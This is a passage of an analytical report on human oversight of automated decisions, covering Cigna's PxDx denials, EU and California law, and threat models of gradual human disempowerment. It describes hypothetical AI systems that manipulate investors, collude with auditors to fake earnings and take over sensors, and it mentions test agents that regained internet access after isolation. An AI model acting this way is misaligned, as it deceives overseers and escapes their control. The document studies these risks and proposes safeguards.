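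In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment, applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. The patient has already had the treatment, and a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them if Cigna refuses to pay. Providers can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code, or appeal. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

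Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% that Cigna did not pay automatically, the software approved about 4.7 million claims over the same period, and many patients and doctors were paid sooner. But a limit of 50 claims per batch doesn't show that anyone examined each claim. Cigna also says it based PxDx largely on the processes of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system automatically blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject claims on medical grounds.

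The reviewer's job is to find the claims for which Cigna's list is wrong. Cigna's best argument is that the list was usually right, because a longer review would reach the same answer if a test is useful for only a few conditions and the patient has none of them. But Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

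His case shows that Cigna could undo a wrong denial, but only after the patient noticed it and kept objecting. The company expected about 5% of people to appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without further review. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House committee saw the high success rate of PxDx appeals as a sign that patients were paying for care that Cigna should have covered. The suspicion is reasonable, but patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate can't show how many of the other denials were wrong.

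### Authority without time or a reason to refuse

The Cigna case separates the difficulty of the work from the conditions under which people review it, two things that arguments about AI usually combine. The medical directors were qualified to make the decisions and had formal authority to refuse a denial. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access, because the process did not show them the patient's file.

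The doctors also had little reason to refuse. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. The company says they had no incentive to deny claims, which may be true in that it paid no bonus for denials. But a doctor whose employer measures speed has a good reason to sign when signing takes a second and investigating takes several minutes.

Cigna could also limit its reviewers' workload, unlike the patent offices and journals in Naito's model. It decided which procedures to put on the list and how many doctors to employ, though it did not control how many bills arrived. Alan Muney, the executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would have required many more medical directors and called it "not efficient".

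### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed two of their three claims to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). One alleges that Cigna broke its duty to administer health plans according to their terms, under which a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The other relies on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

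Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system and signed off on its results. Drozd disagreed, finding that a plan requiring a medical director's decision could not be read as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna had worked this way. He also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six original plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the process on their claims, and they offered no evidence in reply.

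In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, removed another plaintiff and left two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent other patients as a class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

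### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

European law has also had to address whether a person who signs a decision has really made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

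The rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but guidance from Europe's data protection authorities says a company cannot avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file would probably fail this test, though the regulation does not govern Cigna's treatment of patients in the United States.

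In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain its data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say a person had decided, the agency could say it had only supplied a score, and the borrower would have no effective rights against either.

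The court considered how much the score influenced the outcome, rather than who formally made the decision. Suppose a bank's staff reject 990 of every 1,000 applicants with a low score. The bank can truthfully say that a person handled every application, but the score settled almost all of them. The staff may still have been careful, since low scores may identify bad risks well. But when a score has this much influence, applicants need a way to challenge the score itself.

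The SCHUFA ruling does not ban credit scoring, because the exceptions in Article 22 still apply. The remedy depends largely on people knowing that a score counted against them and being willing to contest it. If as few people contested their scores as Cigna expected to appeal its denials, most wrong decisions would stand.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before anyone complains. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of what the Act calls "automation bias". For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

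Awareness of automation bias is weak protection, because a medical director who knows about it may still have only 1.2 seconds to review a claim. Naito notes that giving reviewers explanations of a system's output has also often failed to reduce the bias. Most of Article 14 concerns the product, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer must clear. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it sets no minimum time for a review.

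These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until those dates, companies can deploy such systems without meeting Article 14.

A European insurer with a process like PxDx might never have to meet the AI Act's oversight requirement. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not private insurers' decisions on claims. Article 22 of the GDPR is better suited to a case like Cigna's because it applies to automated processing, however simple.

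### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate its result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

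National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks the file and finds the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag to dismiss them.

This comes closer than "solely" to describing what a reviewer must do. A manager who only agrees with the software has not corroborated its output. Under a similar rule, Cigna's medical directors would have needed information beyond the mismatch between two codes. The law also requires an employer to tell a dismissed employee that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the system's output.

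But the Act does not define "primarily", so an employer could claim that the software was only one factor among several. A reviewer could also open the personnel file for a few seconds and report that it supported the result. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the Act is narrower than a version the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected contractors as well as employees.

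### Whether such rules make matters worse

Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on what people can do. He found that people often can't perform the oversight assigned to them. They struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and some of their overrides make decisions less accurate or less fair. The policies nevertheless give the public and officials a false sense of security. An agency can keep using a flawed algorithm and answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

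Green writes about governments, but Cigna's experience fits his argument. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. Openly automatic denials would have been much harder to defend in states that require a doctor's review. The doctor's signature took very little effort and let the company argue that it was complying, as it later did in court.

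A nominal reviewer can also take the blame for a system they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, much of the blame fell on the operators, although the systems' design had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

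Cigna's medical directors fit the idea only partly. Their names were on the denial letters, and some appeared in the press, but the patients sued the company. Unlike pilots confused by their instruments, the doctors knew they hadn't looked, even if they couldn't know which denials were wrong. So they share some responsibility for continuing to sign, although the company designed the process and set the pace.

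Despite Green's criticism, legislators have a reason to keep requiring human review. The patients in California could challenge PxDx because their plans and state law promised them a doctor's decision. Without that promise, Cigna could have denied the same claims automatically, and the patients would have had much less to sue over. But the promise did little for patients for more than a decade, until somebody showed reporters the company's internal records.

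### Requiring evidence of review

Lawmakers could require organisations to show that review takes place by reporting how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they refuse to sign off. Cigna already counted how many PxDx cases each doctor handled every month. With those counts and the average time per case, a regulator could have seen the problem without a leak.

Each measure has weaknesses. If the law required doctors to spend at least one minute on each file, a doctor could leave the file open for a minute while doing something else. A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the software is wrong. If 1% of the 300,000 denials were mistaken, careful doctors would have refused about 3,000. A rate far below 1% would then be a warning sign, but a fixed quota would push doctors to refuse denials at random.

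A regulator could get around both problems by having independent doctors review a random sample. Suppose they examined 400 denials and found 40 wrong, while the company's own doctors had rejected almost none of the proposed denials. The regulator could be fairly confident that between 7% and 13% of all 300,000 denials were wrong, or 21,000 to 39,000. At 20 minutes per case, the review would take about 133 hours, a third more than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000.

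Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. For a process like PxDx, this could mean giving doctors a trial batch that includes some wrongful denials and counting how many they catch at the intended speed. If the doctors missed most of them, the organisation would have to give reviewers more time or stop presenting their signatures as a safeguard.

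## An economy in which AI does most of the work

A company whose managers no longer understand its work still has to deal with outsiders who might. Customers can leave, auditors can refuse to approve the accounts, and reporters and courts can examine its conduct, as they did with Cigna. In the economy-wide form of the claim, AI also does most of these outsiders' work. AI assistants choose products for customers, AI auditors check AI accountants, and officials rely on AI to draft and enforce rules. People still own the shares, cast the votes and sign the laws, but this gives them little influence over what happens.

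### Steering by measures that look good

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, described an economy in which AI does most of the work. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. For example, a campaign that wants a voter's support can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help the voter figure out which candidate would improve society gets no quick result to learn from. Because machine learning can search a huge number of strategies, Christiano expects it to help much more with measurable goals than with what people hoped those measures stood for.

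One of his examples is police work. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month and victims report 60% of them. An AI system that prevents a tenth of the crimes lowers the number of reports from 600 to 540. Another system prevents no crimes but makes reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims do it, which lowers the number to 400. If the city rewards falling reports, it rewards the second system more.

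Christiano expects people to catch such failures for a while, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. In his scenario, as the economy becomes more complex, this work also becomes too hard for people, so they hand it to AI systems that pursue measures of their own. Investors own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is having the effect they wanted. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time.

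*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a hypothetical society that handles AI more competently. AI runs factories, designs machines and manages investments, and at first people can follow what is going on. Later they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results, such as whether the products sell and whether their savings grow.

Some early failures are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake earnings. People penalise AI systems for any fraud discovered later, audit the auditors, and install more cameras and sensors. The repairs work, and for years life improves in every way people can measure.

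But AI also builds and maintains the sensors. When investigators take a factory apart, they find components whose purpose they can't work out. Some AI auditors tell them there is no problem, while more sceptical ones always report a danger but can't explain it in a way people would understand. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors, and people are dead or powerless.

For much of this scenario, people could still shut the new factories down. But long before they lose that ability, they stop being able to understand faults, so they have no good grounds for deciding to shut the factories down. A country that shut its factories down alone would also fall behind its rivals militarily.

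In the discussion of his 2019 essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe. For this story, he assumed that alignment would be harder, society would cope better and the result would be worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

One reader asked why an inspecting AI wouldn't expose the plot to earn a reward, as Karnofsky's competing auditors would. Christiano agreed that this would work if people could understand the explanation. The ending therefore requires AI plans that people can't follow even when another AI points out the danger. The earlier loss of control doesn't require such plans, because people may start judging work by its results when there is too much of it to examine.

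### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions depend on them. Companies need employees, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These people can strike, resign or refuse an order, so institutions have to take some account of what they want. As AI replaces human labour and thought, this pressure weakens even if nobody changes the formal rules.

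Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, and a general strike halves wages. The government loses 30% of its revenue and has a strong reason to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only 10% of revenue, a strike that halves wages reduces revenue by only 5%.

These effects can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for campaigns and media that favour more automation, and the resulting laws can make people even less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without a sudden takeover.

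The closest comparison is a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on taxes from AI would likewise have little incentive to look after their citizens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states where most people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. With this correction, the comparison fits gradual disempowerment better, because it shows that people can be fairly well off without having much power. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, suggests that strong institutions can survive resource income if they already exist when it arrives. This supports the paper's proposal to tax AI use before governments stop depending on their citizens'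 work.

Human influence could also weaken while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are cheaper or more capable, they can outcompete people working alone even when their work reflects human values less well. Job counts would not show this, because every team still includes a person.

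In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument of Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter ones he has seen, but he is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects cheap models to spread AI widely, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. He points out that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but societies rarely unite in this way. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to do so either, especially across the US-China border.

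This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI systems conspire, but gradual disempowerment doesn't need a conspiracy. If a hundred employers each replace their staff to save money, the workers lose their bargaining power without the employers agreeing on anything. Wide ownership of AI would help more, because people could live on the income from it. But the investors in Christiano's scenario own companies and still can't direct them, so ownership may protect people's living standards better than it protects their control.

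The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, openly or not, that technical progress will be uninterrupted. A long plateau would give governments time to respond while they still needed workers and taxpayers.

### When the careful firm loses

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalise companies that insist on strict human oversight. How strong this pressure is depends largely on who pays for mistakes.

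Suppose two firms use the same agents to prepare customs forms for importers. Each form costs $5 in computing. One in 500 contains a serious fault, which causes $20,000 of damage if nobody catches it. The careful firm pays someone $10 to spend 12 minutes on every form, and this catches four faults in five. The fast firm reviews nothing. Review saves a firm money when

q × d × F > r

where q is the chance of a fault, d the share of faults that review catches, F the damage the firm itself has to pay for and r the cost of a review. With these figures, review pays only if the firm bears more than $6,250 of the damage from each fault.

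| Situation | Careful firm's cost per form | Fast firm's cost per form |
|---|---|---|
| Firms pay 10% of the damage | $15.80 | $9.00 |
| Firms pay all of it | $23.00 | $45.00 |
| Firms pay all of it, and agents make a tenth as many faults | $15.80 | $9.00 |
| An insurer pays all of it and charges both firms the same | $39.00 | $29.00 |

When importers bear most of the damage, the fast firm can undercut the careful one even though the total cost to everyone of the fast firm's service is almost twice as high. Importers might pay extra for careful work, but an importer that sends 50 forms a year would see a serious fault from the fast firm only about once in ten years, too rarely for it to tell the firms apart.

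Full liability reverses the result at the original fault rate. But liability works only if victims can find someone to hold responsible, which is difficult when many copies of an agent act for many people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. Its assets could pay for harm the agents cause. The paper answers the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that AI will become more important in the economy anyway. An A-corp's owners would have a financial reason to care about faults, but they wouldn't necessarily be better at finding them.

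If the agents improve until only one form in 5,000 is faulty, the fast firm wins again, even with full liability. A $10 review then prevents only $3.20 of damage on average, so each firm has good reason to drop it. But if every firm does, there may be few people left to notice if the fault rate rises again.

Liability also gives firms too little reason to prevent rare disasters. Suppose one form in a million leads to $1 billion of damage, and review would prevent four in five such disasters. Each review would be worth $800 to society. A firm with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the review is worth only $4 to the firm.

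Compulsory insurance could cover such losses, provided the insurer can afford them. It encourages review only if the insurer charges careful firms less. In the example, the careful firm causes an average of $8 in damage per form and the fast firm causes $40. If the two have equal shares of the market and the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge both $24 a form. An insurer that planted faults in both firms' work could charge them different rates, and the careful firm would outcompete the fast one.

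A rule that everyone must spend 12 minutes on each form would remove the fast firm's price advantage, though competitors in countries without the rule could still charge less. Requiring only a signature would leave the advantage in place, because a ten-second glance costs 14 cents at the same wage. Kulveit and colleagues regard oversight rules as stopgaps, since the incentive to get around them remains.

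### The cost of switching off

People may have a clear legal right to switch off an AI system and still be unable to exercise that right. Suppose a group of hospitals relies on agents to process 1,000 medicine orders a day, and the remaining staff can handle only 100 by hand. After a ten-day shutdown, 9,000 orders are waiting. If the agents can handle 1,200 a day when they restart, clearing the backlog takes another 45 days, and patients need many of the medicines long before that.

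The cost of stopping the agents also changes how much evidence managers need. If leaving a dangerous flaw in place would do $100 million of harm and a shutdown would cost $1 million, managers should stop the agents once they think the chance of a flaw is above 1%. If a shutdown would cost $40 million because few people can take over, the threshold is 40%. As a hospital comes to depend more on its agents, its managers need stronger evidence to justify stopping them and have fewer people who can find that evidence.

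The worst case in Christiano's 2019 essay is a crisis, such as a war or serious cyberattack, that makes many automated systems fail together. Each failure puts the other systems in conditions they weren't trained for, and people can no longer run things without them. He also describes military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. Avoiding this would take a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence on them beforehand, which he thinks could be very expensive.

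Dependence alone doesn't mean that people have lost control. Nobody can switch off a country's electricity without great harm, but engineers understand the grid, can isolate part of it and can repair it while the rest keeps running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. A society that couldn't run its hospitals without AI this year, but could train enough staff over the next ten years, would still have a realistic way to restore its influence.

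Hospitals and banks could stay able to switch off their AI by practising without it, paying for a second system built on a different model, and learning to shut the AI down one department at a time. These measures cost money every year and help only in an emergency, so they are easy to cut when competitors don't take them.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this picture. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but to unfold over decades, and they think people can stay in control throughout.

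*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes a long series of steps between a more capable model and changes in society. Developers first have to turn the model into useful products. Users then have to learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step has its own speed limits, which a better model doesn't remove. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems caused by not modernising it have become obvious. Electrification was similarly slow, because factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work.

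AI causes harm and benefit mainly when people deploy it, so Narayanan and Kapoor see many opportunities to intervene. A hospital can decide what an agent may do, a regulator can require tests, and an insurer can refuse cover. These limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend more of their time specifying what it should do and supervising it. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over much physical labour and many workers moved to operating and monitoring them. Operators can supervise an agent without reading every output by restricting its access, monitoring it automatically, installing circuit breakers that halt it under set conditions, and using formal proofs where these are available. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such methods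 can control AI even if its goals aren't fully aligned with people's, and they don't think this is especially hard or needs a scientific breakthrough.

Firms also have commercial reasons to keep control, because an AI system that makes expensive mistakes is a bad product. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong safety record, kept expanding, while Uber and Cruise left the business after serious accidents. These companies resemble the firms in the customs example that pay for most of the damage themselves, since a crash is visible and the public knows whose car it was. Where firms can shift the harm onto others, as social media companies often have, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulation is necessary.

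### Replies and counter-replies

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Alexander thinks the main question is whether AI can improve itself in this way, and he disputes that it will spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They answer that self-improvement wouldn't remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory. They also wrote in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast makes that judgement look weaker, but faster research inside a laboratory doesn't show that hospitals or factories will change sooner.

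The barriers to adoption may weaken. At present, a company often needs people who understand both its business and the technology to put AI to use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects AI to take over this work. A farm could then adopt AI faster, but no one would need to learn how the new system works to install it. Some barriers would remain, because AI can't persuade a legislature to amend a law sooner by writing better software.

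The 2026 incidents count partly against the claim that control is fairly easy. OpenAI tried to isolate its test agents, but they reached the internet again within a day of the restart on 7 July. Yet many of the repairs were familiar security measures, such as better monitoring and faster shutdowns, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that control doesn't need new science. The incidents show that a company may fail to use known methods properly even when it has strong reasons to use them.

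More jobs in supervision also wouldn't guarantee more control, as the case of Cigna's doctors shows. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI, and objects that AI this capable would hardly be normal. A chief executive who still checked the AI's reasoning and sometimes rejected its advice would remain in control, but one who always followed it would be a nominal overseer, however slowly the company had reached that point.

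*AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether they are right. A stronger reason for caution is that their essay covers advanced but controllable AI and doesn't try to describe what comes after it, which they consider too far off to predict. Christiano and Kulveit's scenarios are partly about that later period, so both sides could be right if institutions adapt slowly at first and lose control only after AI has taken over most of the work.

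### How much work AI does in 2026

AI does not yet do most of the work in the economy. In the US Census Bureau's survey, 22% of firms were using AI in at least one business function by July 2026. This figure counts a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a company whose AI agents write all its software.

Large companies seem to be further ahead in using AI agents, since 40% of those in McKinsey's survey were scaling up their use. That figure doesn't measure how much of the companies' work the agents do or how closely people check it.

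Medicine offers some support for their view of jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since his prediction. The figures don't show whether the radiologists examine each scan as carefully as before, and the fall in unassisted detection among Polish endoscopists is a reason to check.

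AI laboratories are much closer than the wider economy to having AI do most of the work, with Claude writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. A sector could come to depend on AI before AI does most of its work. If most hospitals in a country used the same model to order medicines, the model would do only a small part of their work, but they would find it very hard to switch off. Measuring this dependence would require asking firms whether they use AI, how long they could operate without it, and how many of their staff could take over its work.

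## Comprehension audits and limits on output

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, points out that someone can approve or reject a piece of work without understanding any of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test understanding directly. Independent auditors would question AI researchers about work the researchers had accepted, and the laboratory would halt any release that depended on work they couldn't explain.

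### How an audit works

Auditors examine a *contribution*, which is any piece of research that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a change to how it trains a model. One contribution may include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results are responsible for all of it, even if agents did nearly everything.

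The auditors need as much expertise as the laboratory's specialists. They follow its research and choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because the work is important or shows signs of hasty review. Before telling the team about the audit, they read the code, the results and the records of how the team made its decisions. They then call the people responsible for the work to a meeting at short notice, so nobody has much time to study.

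The audit meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Researchers may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or produce an answer. They must also say if they learned something only after accepting the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

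The team then passes, passes on condition that it fills a less serious gap by a deadline, or fails. After a failure, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands the work. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force meanwhile. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must roll back the affected releases. If a team postpones the meeting past its deadline, the team's work also goes on hold.

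An audit mainly tests understanding, which is one of the five steps in the power to correct, and a failed audit forces the laboratory to stop. An audit provides less evidence about whether the team would have noticed a fault on its own, because the auditor's question may have drawn the team's attention to it.

### What the researchers have to understand

Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of required understanding.

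| Required level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the trained model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The lowest tier exists because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer. A researcher would have to explain how a training program chooses its data, but not why the resulting model became better at chess. Only one team member needs to answer each question well, since large projects divide the work. If the expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who keep building on it would have about two months to learn it.

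Two invented cases, drafted with Claude, show how the grading would work. In one, a program tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the program, and people reviewed every pull request. The team explains the design well. But when an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team's leader says the program excludes it, when it actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs.

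Suppose the program averages three test scores, each out of 100. A run that scores 95 on the first test and then crashes might receive 80 for each of the other two tests. It would average 85 and beat a completed run that scored 84 on all three. One of the invented scores might be for safety. The team doesn't know whether this has ever happened, so it fails the audit.

In the other case, a benchmark score changed by six points in one run, and an engineer repeated the test and reported the second result. The engineer lists the possible causes, admits not knowing which is right, and can't justify discarding the first run. The team still passes because the engineer understands this weakness once the auditor points it out. The auditors recommend more careful work but don't block the release. A pass therefore certifies that the team understands its work, but the result could still be wrong, so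 a laboratory would still need its ordinary safety tests.

### What a sample can find

Auditors can examine only a small part of a laboratory's work. Suppose a share f of contributions would fail an audit. If the auditors choose n of them at random and failures are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability p, they need

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

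| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Bodkin and colleagues give the figures in the first three rows, and the last row uses the same calculation. They expect a pair of full-time auditors to complete about two audits a week. At that rate, 17 audits would take less than nine weeks, and 4,603 would take about 44 years.

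Seventeen passes in a row would still leave a lot of doubt, because if 10% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would all pass about one time in six. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17.

Sampling can find widespread ignorance with few audits, which is its main purpose here, but it can miss a rare, grave fault. If a laboratory finishes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and nobody understands one dangerous change among them, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. If warning signs narrowed the search to the right 50 contributions, the chance would rise to 34%. For warning signs, auditors could look at how precisely staff instruct their agents, how often they question the results and how long they spend inspecting them, though a dangerous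 change may look routine.

### A minimum level of understanding

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold* as the least understanding a person needs to oversee AI in a given role, rather than on a particular piece of work. A person above this threshold can find errors in plausible-looking output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a task should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a doctor who notices that an AI summary contradicts itself but can't work out which diagnosis fits the patient would fall below the threshold.

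The standard doesn't require people to be able to do the whole job by hand. A developer can forget a programming language's exact commands but has to know what the program assumes and how it might fail. To check this, Lin and colleagues recommend regular tests without AI, in which a developer diagnoses a planted bug or a doctor looks for planted errors in a patient's chart.

They argue that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they don't show that the threshold exists or measure where it lies. A gradual decline could look just as sudden. If a developer's chance of repairing an unusual failure fell steadily from 90% to 30% over three years, and such failures happened only once in three years, the developer might not notice the decline until a repair failed. Regular tests would help in either case, though somebody would have to choose the pass mark.

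Their proposal is most useful where nobody in a role can meet the standard. The organisation then has to redesign the system, change the role (for example, by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to someone who can carry it. Under this rule, Cigna would have had to give its doctors the patients' files and time to read them, or accept that the company itself was denying the claims.

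### Limiting what reaches reviewers

Tests of understanding don't give reviewers more time. Naito's Flow-by-Flow would instead limit the amount of work that reaches them. An institution sets a maximum number of review hours per week and a limit on how many items each person can submit. It also scores each submission by features that a computer can count:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a feature such as length, divided by its median value in past submissions, and each w is a weight. If every weight is 1, a patent application with twice the median number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Computing the score doesn't require judging the content, which would take reviewers' time or depend on an AI that makes mistakes.

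People who exceed the limits have to give up some of their time. In one version, someone whose submission scored eight times the permitted level would spend 16 hours waiting at an office that checks their identity. A fee would let rich applicants submit as much as they liked. Under the waiting rule, they could still hire people to wait, but each of them would have to spend their own time. Naito doesn't recommend this version, which would be especially hard on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. The example shows only that an institution could ration review without judging content.

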